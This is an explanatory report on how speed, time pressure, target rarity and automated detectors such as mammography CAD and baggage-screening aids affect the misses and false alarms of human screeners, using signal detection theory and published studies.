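# Speed, missed findings and false alarms when people screen with automated detectors

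## Screening with an automated detector, and how its speed and errors are counted

Screening means examining a large number of cases, nearly all of them harmless, to find the few that are dangerous. Radiologists screen mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) for cancer, laboratory staff screen cervical smears for abnormal cells, airport officers screen X-ray images of bags for weapons, and security analysts screen computer network alerts for intrusions. People in all these jobs increasingly work with an automated detector, which is software that marks suspicious places in a case, ranks cases by risk, or removes some cases from human review. The software can let each person handle more cases in an hour, and managers and regulators then have to decide how many more each person should handle. Their decision affects two kinds of error, passing a dangerous case and stopping a harmless one.

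### A radiologist and a detector

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes the routine at BreastScreen Norway, which resembles that of most organised programmes in Europe. Two radiologists separately read each woman's images and score each breast from 1 (no sign of malignancy) to 5 (high suspicion). If either radiologist gives a score of 2 or more, radiologists at a consensus meeting decide whether to call the woman back for further tests. In 2024 the median reading took 25 seconds, but a minority took far longer, which raised the mean to 41 seconds. The programme called back 3.2% of the women it screened and found cancer in 0.63%.

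Transpara, a commercial detector from Screenpoint Medical, marks groups of calcifications (small deposits of calcium) and areas of soft tissue that may be cancer, and scores each for how likely it is to be cancer. The American register of medical devices, AccessGUDID (2024), in *DEVICE: Transpara*, lists it as an aid for physicians to use while reading images, with a warning not to manage patients on its output alone. The software also scores the whole examination from 1 to 10, and is calibrated so that roughly a tenth of all examinations get each score, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* (2025). If about 6 women in 1,000 have cancer and 100 in 1,000 score 10, more than nine in ten of the women with that top score do not have cancer.

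The radiologist can accept a mark, dismiss it, or flag something the software left unmarked. *ESR Essentials*, the recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), treats all such software as an optional aid whose findings the radiologist may always overrule.

Screening works in much the same way in the other settings, but people screen slides, bags or alerts instead of mammograms. A flag leads to a second look at the slide, a search of the bag or an investigation of the alert.

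### The error measures

A target is whatever the reader is searching for, and prevalence is the share of all cases that contain one. Sensitivity, or hit rate, is the share of cases with a target that the reader flags, and the miss rate is one minus sensitivity. Specificity is the share of cases without a target that the reader passes, and the false-alarm rate is one minus specificity.

At a prevalence of 6 per 1,000, a batch of 10,000 mammograms contains 60 with cancer and 9,940 without. Sensitivity depends only on the 60, so a drop of one percentage point adds less than one miss. The same drop in specificity, which depends only on the 9,940, adds 99 false alarms. The overall percentage of correct decisions is useless here, because a reader who called every mammogram normal without looking would be right 99.4% of the time.

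The recall rate is the share of screened people whom the programme calls back for further tests. American sources, among them the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *BCSC Standard Definitions, Version 4* (2025), also use the term abnormal interpretation rate, for all positive examinations divided by all examinations. If every flag leads to a recall, then

recall rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate.

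With 80% sensitivity and a 3% false-alarm rate, the formula gives 0.5% plus 3.0%, or about 3.5%. Nearly all of a recall rate consists of false alarms, so it is a fair guide to them and a very poor guide to misses. (Where two people read each case, the rule for settling their disagreements comes between a flag and a recall. In Norway 7.2% of examinations went to consensus and fewer than half of those women came back for tests.)

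Misses are harder to count than false alarms, because a woman whose cancer the reader overlooked goes home with a normal result. Programmes therefore count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. In England, where women are screened every three years, about 8 in 1,000 are diagnosed with cancer at screening and about 3 more develop an interval cancer, according to the health service's guidance, *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2020). Most interval cancers are not reader errors. When reviewers go back to the earlier mammograms, they find that about 80 in 100 were normal, 13 show a cancer that most screeners would not have detected, and 7 show one that most would have.

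Sensitivity depends a good deal on what counts as a miss. The English figures give a sensitivity of 73% (8 found out of 11) if every interval cancer counts, but 93% (8 out of 8.6) if only the fifth with a cancer visible on the earlier images count.

Measured sensitivity also depends on the follow-up rule. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium gives the example of a woman who has a negative mammogram on 1 January, then a positive one on 1 November and a cancer diagnosis the same day. The American College of Radiology counts a negative reading as a miss if cancer is diagnosed within 365 days, so it counts the January reading as a miss. The Consortium ends follow-up at the next screening mammogram, so it counts the same reading as a correct negative. Its rule therefore gives higher sensitivities for the same readings.

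### Criterion and discriminability

In 1949 Garland, the president of the Radiological Society of North America, told its members that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. His colleagues found this disturbing and could not explain it. According to *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), part of the reason was that some radiologists needed less evidence than others to call an image abnormal. Signal detection theory is the standard way to measure this difference separately from differences in skill.

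The theory treats the reader's overall suspicion about a case as a single number. Cases with a target produce higher numbers on average, but their numbers overlap with those of cases without one, because some cancers look harmless and some healthy tissue looks like cancer. The reader flags every case whose number is above a cut-off, called the criterion. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (2019) applies the same description to airport officers.

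Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the reader cannot tell the groups apart. The position of the criterion, written c, is measured from the point halfway between the averages. It is positive for a stricter reader, who demands more evidence before flagging, and negative for a more lenient one.

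In its simplest version the theory assumes that both groups follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread. Put the average of the harmless cases at −d′/2 and the average of the cases with a target at +d′/2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The two rates are then the shares of each group that lie above c:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, which any spreadsheet can calculate. Both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are needed to calculate either d′ or c. If z is the inverse of Φ, then d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) and c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

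The table shows two ways a reader who starts at d′ = 3 and c = 0.5 can get worse. The last two columns give counts for 10,000 cases at a prevalence of 6 per 1,000.

| | d′ | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.5 | 84% | 2.3% | 9.5 | 226 |
| Stricter criterion | 3 | 0.8 | 76% | 1.1% | 14.5 | 107 |
| Poorer discriminability | 2.5 | 0.5 | 77% | 4.0% | 13.6 | 398 |

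Suppose a manager speeds up a reading room and then finds about 14 misses per 10,000, up from 9 or 10. Either of the lower rows fits, so the manager can't tell from the misses alone what changed. The readers may see as well as before but have become choosier about what they flag, in which case false alarms have halved. Or they may have become worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, in which case false alarms have gone up by three quarters.

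A stricter criterion and a lower d′ need different remedies. If the criterion has become stricter, telling readers to flag more readily can restore the original hit rate and return false alarms to their original level. If d′ has fallen to 2.5, the same instruction restores the 84% hit rate only at a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, or about 660 false alarms per 10,000, nearly three times the original number. Those readers need something that improves what they see, such as more time or better images.

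Whether the false-alarm rate rises, falls or stays steady doesn't alone show whether discriminability has changed, so an analyst has to calculate d′. Suppose d′ falls to 2.5 and the readers also become a little stricter, with c at 0.75. Their hit rate drops to 69%, but their false-alarm rate stays at 2.3%.

Software also has a discriminability and a criterion. Its criterion is the score above which it marks a place or sorts a case into the high-risk group, and someone has to choose that score. A vendor can raise a detector's hit rate by lowering the criterion, so a hit rate means almost nothing without a false-alarm rate.

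In this report, as in medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate, but psychologists, Stanislaw and Todorov among them, often use it for discriminability. The calculation of d′ also assumes that cases with and without a target vary equally. Cases with a target often vary more, as *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (2026) points out, and then the calculated d′ can shift when only the criterion has moved. Testing the assumption takes more than one pair of hit and false-alarm rates. Graded scores provide these, because each step on the scale acts as a separate criterion: a five-point scale like Norway's yields four pairs. Plotted against each other, the hit and false-alarm rates trace a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve measures discriminability without relying on any one criterion, and runs from 0.5 for guessing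 to 1 for perfect separation.

### When faster reading finds more

Throughput is the number of cases completed per unit of human time. Suppose a radiologist has a sensitivity of 80% when reading 40 mammograms an hour and 75% when reading 60. The sensitivities are invented for illustration, but the pace is realistic. An older European guideline, which Hovda and colleagues cite, recommends 60 an hour.

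If the programme has 10,000 mammograms to read, 60 of them with cancer, readers miss 12 cancers at the slower pace and 15 at the faster pace. The faster pace cuts the reading time to 167 hours, down from 250. Whether the programme should accept three more missed cancers to save 83 hours depends on how else it could use the time and on the consequences of an extra miss.

The faster reader, however, finds more cancers per hour, 60 × 0.006 × 0.75 = 0.27 compared with 40 × 0.006 × 0.80 = 0.19 for the slower one. The hourly figure is the one that matters when people are waiting unscreened because there are too few readers. Suppose a service has 15,000 unread mammograms, each from a different woman, and 250 hours of reading time. At 40 an hour, the readers get through 10,000 mammograms, find 48 cancers and miss 12, leaving 5,000 women in the queue, 30 of whom have cancer. At 60 an hour, they read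 all the mammograms, find 67 or 68 cancers and miss 22 or 23. The total number of undetected cancers falls from 42 to about 22, but the number missed by readers rises from 12 to about 22, so a service that reported only its misses would appear to have got much worse.

In general, people who screen faster find more targets per hour as long as sensitivity falls by a smaller proportion than the time per case. Going from 40 to 60 cases an hour cuts the time per case by a third, so sensitivity would also have to fall by a third, from 80% to about 53%, before the gain disappeared. That is a large drop, but this calculation overstates the benefit of speed in two ways.

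Reading speed leaves out the work that flags create. Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each woman called back. At a recall rate of 3.2%, someone reading 60 mammograms an hour creates nearly two hours of further work per hour of reading, and someone reading 40 creates about an hour and a quarter. If the same radiologists do both jobs, the queue may just move from the reading room to the clinic.

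The sum also gives equal weight to a woman in the queue and a woman with a missed cancer. The first will still have her mammogram read, perhaps in a few weeks, while the second has been told that her result is normal and may not return for two or three years. How much a backlog justifies faster reading therefore depends on how long people in it would otherwise wait. Once the readers have cleared the backlog, the number of cases is fixed again and extra speed only adds misses.

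### Three kinds of speed gain

The faster readers considered so far spend less time on each case. A detector might help them do this by pointing to the places that deserve attention, which is how the US Food and Drug Administration defines computer-assisted detection in *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images* (2022). The reader still sees every case, so the marks and the shorter time can add errors only by changing the reader's own criterion or discriminability.

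A programme can also save time by having people read fewer cases, even if nobody reads faster. The FDA's guidance mentions software that identifies normal scans so that no clinician needs to look at them. Hovda and colleagues consider a milder version, in which software replaces one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. They assume each reading takes a minute, with or without the software, so 10,000 mammograms take 333 hours with two radiologists and 167 with one. The programme's throughput doubles, but each radiologist still reads the same number of mammograms an hour. If the software removes mainly the easy cases, as in schemes that send only high-risk mammograms to two people, the remaining readings may take longer than a minute each. Readings per hour could then fall even as the programme as a whole speeds up.

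When software removes a case so that no human reads it, the software's miss rate applies to that case, however skilled the radiologists are.

Shorter waits need not save any human time. If a radiologist reads 40 scans an hour, the scan in position 161 of a 200-scan queue waits four hours. If software moves it to the front, the radiologist sees it at once, and each of the 160 scans that were ahead of it waits another minute and a half. The whole queue still takes five hours, and the average wait is unchanged. Urgent cases wait less, provided the software picks them correctly. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a risk model, Mirai, scored each mammogram as soon as staff had taken it and the clinic used the highest tenth of scores to select women for a quicker route.

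American regulation separates this use from the removal of cases. The federal rule on triage and notification software, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), covers software that alerts clinicians to time-sensitive images without marking the images or removing any from the queue. Manufacturers must show that the software provides effective triage, for instance by shortening the time before a clinician reviews urgent images. The FDA's guidance on detection software uses a similar term, "computer-triage", for devices that reduce or eliminate part of a clinician's work, including the reading of normal scans. If notification software ranks a cancer too low, a radiologist still reads the scan, but later, whereas a cancer that a computer-triage device mistakes for a normal scan may never be read by anyone.

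## What happens to detection when people are made to work faster

An airport officer who sees a knife in an X-ray image can stop searching and send the bag for a hand search. If the officer sees nothing suspicious, the image doesn't show when the search is complete, so the officer has to decide when to give up, and time pressure mainly affects that decision.

### How a search ends

Psychologists often use a self-terminating model of search, in which a person checks one place after another and stops on finding a target. Suppose a bag has 20 places that could hide a weapon and an officer checks four of them a second, so that checking the whole bag takes five seconds. If the bag holds a weapon, and every place is equally likely, the officer finds it after about 2.6 seconds on average. "Target absent" answers therefore take about twice as long as "target present" answers, and a deadline shortens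 them more.

If the officer stops searching after four seconds, four places go unchecked and a fifth of the weapons get through, even if the officer recognises every weapon in the places checked. False alarms fall too, because the officer can't mistake a harmless object for a weapon without looking at it. The officer would seem, from the airport's records, to have adopted a stricter criterion, but the actual cause is that part of each bag went unseen.

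Nearly all bags and mammograms are harmless, so screeners spend nearly all their time on searches that find nothing. If officers spend five seconds on each bag, a manager who asks for a quarter more bags an hour is in effect asking them to stop after four. This small cut probably does less harm than it seems to, because people tend to look first where targets are most likely and leave the least promising places for the last second.

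Large cuts in viewing time reduce accuracy more than small ones. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites an experiment in which people compared faces without software. They were right about 60% of the time when they saw the faces for a fifth of a second, and nearly 90% of the time with either two seconds or no limit, though in another experiment both novices and professional examiners did better with 30 seconds than with two. In searches for shapes, letters and items in X-rayed bags, people under time pressure consistently give up accuracy for speed, according to the review in *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior*.

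Some misses happen even though the person looked in the right place, and searching the rest of the image for longer would not prevent them. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) cites eye-tracking studies of radiologists who had missed cancers. In more than a third of the misses, the radiologist had never looked at the area around the cancer. In the rest, the radiologist had looked there and still passed the case.

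### The low-prevalence effect

People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare, even if nobody hurries them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. They also gave their "absent" answers much faster when tools were rare.

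People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment with realistic baggage X-rays, people missed 20% of targets when half the bags held one and 46% when 2% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists further replications with letters, road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms.

When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before answering "present", so hits and false alarms both fall, and they give up sooner when they have found nothing (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*). Eye movements also show this shorter search, with people looking at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*).

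One early explanation for missed rare targets was haste. After dozens of "absent" answers in a row, people press the same key again before they have thought. Some misses in the laboratory do seem to happen this way, because observers who could correct their last answer caught their mistakes. To test whether haste could explain the whole effect, Wolfe and Van Wert made targets very common, in work that Schneier (2010) quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. With a target in 98% of bags, people became too ready to answer "present" and raised more false alarms, but they did not give those frequent answers any faster. Prevalence therefore changes how readily people answer "present" even when they aren't rushing.

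Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

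The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. Those rates give a discriminability (d′) of about 1.4 and a criterion of about 0.16 in the clinic, and about 1.8 and −0.28 in the laboratory. The radiologists were clearly stricter in the clinic. They may also have been worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue there, but with only 50 cases of each kind, the difference in d′ could easily be due to chance. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence, which weakens the comparison. They argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder with what they believe are real patients.

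Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found the prevalence effect in American airport officers. The officers searched five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. They detected a larger share of the weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when weapons were rare again, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

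People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target if that kind is rare. Players of a baggage-screening game looked for 78 forbidden items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They found 27% of these rare items and 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, the Association for Psychological Science reported in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff, one of the researchers, pointed out that any particular sign of breast cancer can be ten times rarer than breast cancer itself.

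People screening for rare targets already stop searching too soon, and a manager who raises the pace pushes them to stop even sooner. Slowing them down again may not undo the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they were right improved detection, and this also raised false alarms. Some newer remedies have had more success, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* still calls the effect particularly stubborn.

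### Radiologists reading at speed

In a small experiment published in 2015, five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and another 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 readings (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at the faster speed.

The experiment was a pilot, and its result is weak evidence. Even if all 120 readings were independent, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 30 percentage points, and the uncertainty is greater because the readings came from five people and only 53 different scans. Doubling the pace is also far more than most managers would ask for, so the result is a poor guide to the effect of a 10% increase. It may not apply to screening mammograms either, because they contain abnormalities much less often than hospital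 CT scans.

Muroff and Berlin reviewed the literature for the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in 2019 and found no credible link between speed and accuracy, according to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* They wrote that some radiologists believe specialised training and familiarity make people both faster and more accurate, while others believe pressure to produce leaves too little attention for detail. They objected that many of the studies involved a few radiologists reading a few scans, and that fatigue, distraction and the length of the working day are hard to account for. They still concluded that speed does not influence accuracy. That goes further than the evidence they describe, because studies this limited could have missed a real link.

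The pilot and the review mostly address different questions. Muroff and Berlin point out that there are accurate and inaccurate radiologists among both the slow and the fast, but they are describing people working at their natural pace. The pilot compared the same radiologists at their natural pace and at a forced one. A specialist who recognises a normal scan at a glance may well read faster and miss less than a colleague, yet still miss more than she usually does when made to read twice as fast.

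Records of ordinary work make it hard to separate the effect of pace from the difficulty of the cases. Ivanovic and colleagues found that errors in neuroradiology were associated with longer reading times, busier shifts and weekend work, as Imaging Technology News reported in *New data suggests diagnostic errors in neuroradiology were associated with longer interpretation* (2023). The link with longer reading times is probably due to hard scans, which take longer and produce more errors, rather than to slow reading itself. The link with busier shifts is more consistent with the worry about workload, but it doesn't show whether the harm comes from less time per scan or from fatigue.

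Yearly reading volume is different from reading speed. *Reading volume affects mammography performance* (Yee, 2013) describes a test by Rawashdeh and colleagues in which 116 radiologists read the same 60 mammographic cases, 20 of them with cancer. Those who read fewer than 1,000 mammograms a year scored lower than those who read between 1,000 and 5,000. Radiologists who read more than 5,000 a year improved over their careers, while low-volume readers did not necessarily improve. Practice probably explains part of this, though good readers may also take on more screening work.

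At the time, readers had to read at least 490 mammograms a year in the United States, 2,000 in Australia and Canada, and 5,000 in the United Kingdom. At 40 mammograms an hour, even the British minimum takes only 125 hours a year, or about two and a half hours a week. A service can therefore give its readers much more practice without making them read faster.

Researchers do not yet know how much accuracy radiologists lose with each increase in forced pace. In the review *Mandating Limits on Workload, Duty, and Speed in Radiology*, Alexander, Waite, Berlin and colleagues (2022) found that the effects of workload and hours on accuracy had not been quantified. They warned that limits without a scientific basis could do more harm than having none. The American College of Radiology sets no minimum reading time, and researchers quoted in AuntMinnie's *Is it medical negligence to interpret an image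 quickly?* wrote that no such standard would be scientifically justified. Showing that a particular productivity target is safe would require the same missing data.

### Time pressure with an automated aid

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) tested whether software could make up for a shorter time limit. The experimenters randomly assigned 48 novices to a limit of five or ten seconds per bag, and analysed the results of 45. Half the bags held a gun or a knife. Each person saw the whole X-ray image for a fifth of a second and then uncovered it piece by piece with a mouse, so the experimenters could record how much of it they had searched.

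Each participant judged 240 bags, half of them with an automated aid. Before the image appeared, the aid showed a red signal for a threat or a green one for no threat, but it did not show where the threat was. In every block of 60 bags, the aid wrongly signalled a threat for 8 harmless bags and missed 1 weapon, so it was right 85% of the time. The experimenters told participants that the aid could be wrong and to decide for themselves whether to follow it.

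The table gives hit and false-alarm rates calculated from the averages that Rieger and colleagues report. The rows for the time limits combine bags screened with and without the aid, and the rows for the aid combine both time limits.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds | 94% | 13.5% | 90% |
| Five seconds | 85% | 17.5% | 84% |
| Without the aid | 90% | 13% | 88% |
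| With the aid | 90% | 17% | 86% |
| The aid's signal alone | 97% | 27% | 85% |

With a limit of five seconds instead of ten, people missed 15% of the weapons, up from 6%, and raised more false alarms. Their discriminability fell from 2.81 to 1.96, measured with a version of d′ that allows for unequal variance. They also used a stricter criterion for reporting a weapon. The time for a correct "absent" answer fell from about 6.5 seconds to 4.0, but for a correct "present" answer it fell only from 3.1 to 2.4, much as the self-terminating model predicts.

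Hurried people also relied more on their expectations. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons lay in one quarter of the image. People given five seconds were about five percentage points more accurate for weapons in that quarter than elsewhere, but with ten seconds, location made no difference. In an airport, this would help a smuggler who knew where officers look first.

Rieger and colleagues found no sign that the shorter time limit harmed detection less when people had the aid, or that people relied on the aid more when hurried. Overall, the aid increased false alarms without changing the hit rate.

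Yet the people with five seconds could have gained from the aid. Its discriminability was 2.59, well above theirs, and they would have been right slightly more often if they had always copied its signal. The people with ten seconds performed better than the aid, so they had good reason to trust themselves. A manager can't assume that staff will start relying on the software when it outperforms them.

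The artificial setting probably affected the size of these results. The participants were novices, they saw only a small window of each bag at a time, and weapons were hundreds of times more common than at a real checkpoint. The experimenters also told them that failing to answer in time would count as "absent". Some of the extra misses, and some of the apparently stricter criterion, may therefore come from people who ran out of time before deciding.

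Two later laboratory experiments gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each bag, with no aid, a highly reliable aid or a less reliable one. When the aid gave its advice before people looked at the bag, the shorter limit hurt performance with or without the aid. When the advice came after they had inspected it, only people without an aid did worse under time pressure. Time pressure never improved overall performance. People working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

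In a simulated drone mission, people under time pressure relied more on an automated aid. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. An aid can therefore recover some of the accuracy people lose when they work faster, but this depends on how good the aid is, when it gives advice and whether people follow it.

### Longer sessions at the airport

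European rules limit an officer to 20 minutes of continuous baggage X-ray screening, followed by a 10-minute break or a different task. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, write that the limit did not come from research on baggage. It is thought to come from vigilance experiments, in which people watch for simple signals and often start to miss more of them after about 15 minutes.

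Buser and colleagues tested longer screening sessions at an international airport for four months. They compared 22 officers who could screen for up to 60 minutes with 19 who kept to about 20, all in a quiet room away from the passengers. The first group could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average. The hit rate for artificial threat images was 85.5% in the group with longer sessions and 85.7% in the other.

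In the group with longer sessions, the hit rate fell as the session went on when officers handled a high load of images per minute, but held steady at low and average loads. For a typical officer, Buser and colleagues' coefficients imply a hit rate of about 86% at an average load and an average point in the session, and about 81% when both are one standard deviation above average. Officers also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a hand search as time passed.

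Buser and colleagues think that officers save mental effort, without deliberately choosing to, by spending less time on each image, which would help to explain the misses. The results don't fit exhausted attention, which should have made the officers slower, or boredom, which should have made them do worst when there were few bags. If Buser and colleagues are right, a long, busy session is another reason officers give up a search early.

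An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues summarise, found a similar pattern in sessions of up to 30 minutes. Among officers handling more than 5.4 images a minute, the hit rate for artificial threats fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the share they missed more than doubled. Officers with lighter loads showed no decline.

Neither result shows exactly what a faster compulsory pace would do. Buser and colleagues measured load by the number of images an officer completed, so officers who chose to hurry were counted as having a high load. Officers still screening after 50 minutes had also chosen to continue and were probably less tired than those who had stopped, which could hide some of the decline. The airport recorded how many bags officers sent for a hand search but not how many of those bags were harmless, so nobody can calculate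 d′.

Officers in the group with longer sessions said that screening became difficult after 39 minutes on average, and that the ideal session length was about 32 minutes. Buser and colleagues suggest that airports consider sessions of 30 or 40 minutes if other airports get the same results. They expected little overall benefit from preventing high loads at their own airport, because only 15% of the images there came at a high load.

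A much larger companion study, *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), analysed 642,035 decisions on artificial threat images by 1,482 officers at a European airport. The same officers worked at the checkpoint and in a remote room. Their hit rate was 1.14 percentage points higher in the remote room, or about 9% fewer misses. They found threats faster there, but spent about 0.6 seconds longer on images where they missed one.

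Latscha and colleagues suggest that officers facing a queue are less willing to flag a bag because every search holds up the passengers in front of them. Noise may also contribute, and they can't separate the two effects in their study. If the queue is responsible, people can feel pressure to work faster even without a formal productivity target.

Hit rates in this study also fell as sessions went on, and fell more steeply when the load was high, but the changes were tiny. The reported coefficients imply that the hit rate of an officer one standard deviation above average on both time and load drops by about half a percentage point. Differences between officers were much larger. An officer one standard deviation below average in skill would find about 80% of the artificial threats, and an officer one standard deviation above average would find about 92%. Latscha and colleagues conclude that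 better selection and training would raise the hit rate more than moving officers to a quiet room. But the sessions they analysed lasted no more than 25 minutes and the loads were those of ordinary work, so the results do not show what would happen if managers pushed officers well beyond their usual pace.

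## How a detector's marks change what people see and decide

A detector can influence people both by marking something and by marking nothing. Psychologists use "compliance" for acting on a mark, and "reliance" for passing a case, or searching it less, because the detector left it unmarked. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, measure compliance as the share of all alarms, true or false, to which people answer "target present". Reliance is harder to measure because most unmarked cases are harmless and people ought to pass them. Eye tracking helps by showing how thoroughly someone searched an unmarked image.

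Compliance and reliance go wrong for different reasons. People who see many false alarms begin to ignore alarms, including true ones, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. People who rarely see the detector miss a target stop searching the areas it leaves unmarked, so they miss whatever it misses. Lowering a detector's criterion encourages both mistakes, because it makes false alarms more common and missed targets rarer. Following a machine's wrong output, or failing to look where it has marked nothing, is usually called automation bias.

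### Why most marks are false

Targets are so rare in screening that even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. More than nine in ten women with Transpara's top score do not have cancer. Older mammography software did far worse. Yeager's *In CAD We Trust?* works through the numbers with Nishikawa, a breast imaging researcher at the University of Chicago. About 4 women in 1,000 have cancer, and a radiologist may miss one of them. The software put a false mark on every second image on average, and a mammogram has four images, so for every 1,000 women it made about 2,000 false marks and one that could reveal the missed cancer. A radiologist reading 5,000 mammograms a year, the British minimum, would see 10,000 false marks and five useful ones. In a laboratory test with cancer in half the cases, the same radiologist would get one useful mark for every 16 false ones, so the software would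 seem far more helpful than it was in a clinic.

Radiologists have to dismiss nearly every mark. If they recalled women for just 1% of the false marks, they would make up to 20 needless recalls per 1,000 women to find at most one more cancer. In an early study by Freer and Ulissey, described in the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. They found 41 cancers before looking at the marks and a total of 49 afterwards, while the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. Among the 12,860 women in the study, that was about 19 extra recalls for each extra cancer. American radiologists at the time recalled about 24 women for every cancer they found, so on these figures the marks were well worth having.

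Radiologists also discount newer software. At a Stockholm hospital, a detector made by the South Korean company Lunit read the mammograms of about 55,000 women alongside two radiologists. DOTmed reported that doctors recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the software and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist, even though the software identified cancer at a higher rate. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers also worried that radiologists seemed to agree too readily with some of the software's false flags.

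### Computer-aided detection in mammography

The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammography in 1998, after promising results on test sets. This generation of software came before deep learning. In 2001 radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

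The FDA required radiologists to read each mammogram before looking at the software's marks, and not to dismiss a suspicious area because the software hadn't marked it. Used this way, CAD adds a step and can't save time. A radiologist can go faster by looking at the marks first and searching the rest of the image less, but is then more likely to overlook any cancer the software missed.

In 2007 Fenton and his colleagues published a study of CAD in ordinary practice, covering 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities. At the seven facilities that adopted CAD, specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by a fifth, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women in the period with CAD had cancer, so the increase could easily be due to chance. Radiologists found almost the same number of cancers per 1,000 mammograms as before. The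 researchers estimated that CAD led to 157 extra recalls for each extra cancer found, about eight times the figure from Freer and Ulissey.

The before-and-after rates suggest that radiologists became more lenient without getting better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Their d′ was 2.15 before adoption and 2.13 after, while their criterion fell from 0.22 to 0.07. A 2003 Italian study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, showed the same pattern with harder cases. Nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancers had appeared after a negative screen. With CAD they flagged 42% of the cancers, up from 32%, and 24% of the other cases, up from 17%. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.5 both with and without CAD, so a programme could have achieved the same result by telling its radiologists to recall more women.

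The marks may also have changed which cancers radiologists found. At the seven facilities, detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, rose by 34%, and detection of invasive cancer fell by 12%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the pattern is plausible because CAD was good at marking the calcifications that often accompany the early form. Some radiologists welcomed the shift as earlier detection, while others doubted its value because many of these early cancers grow slowly or never become invasive.

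In *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011) repeated the analysis with 1.6 million mammograms from 90 facilities. Specificity was again lower with CAD, and sensitivity to invasive cancer was about the same with or without it.

### Objections and replies

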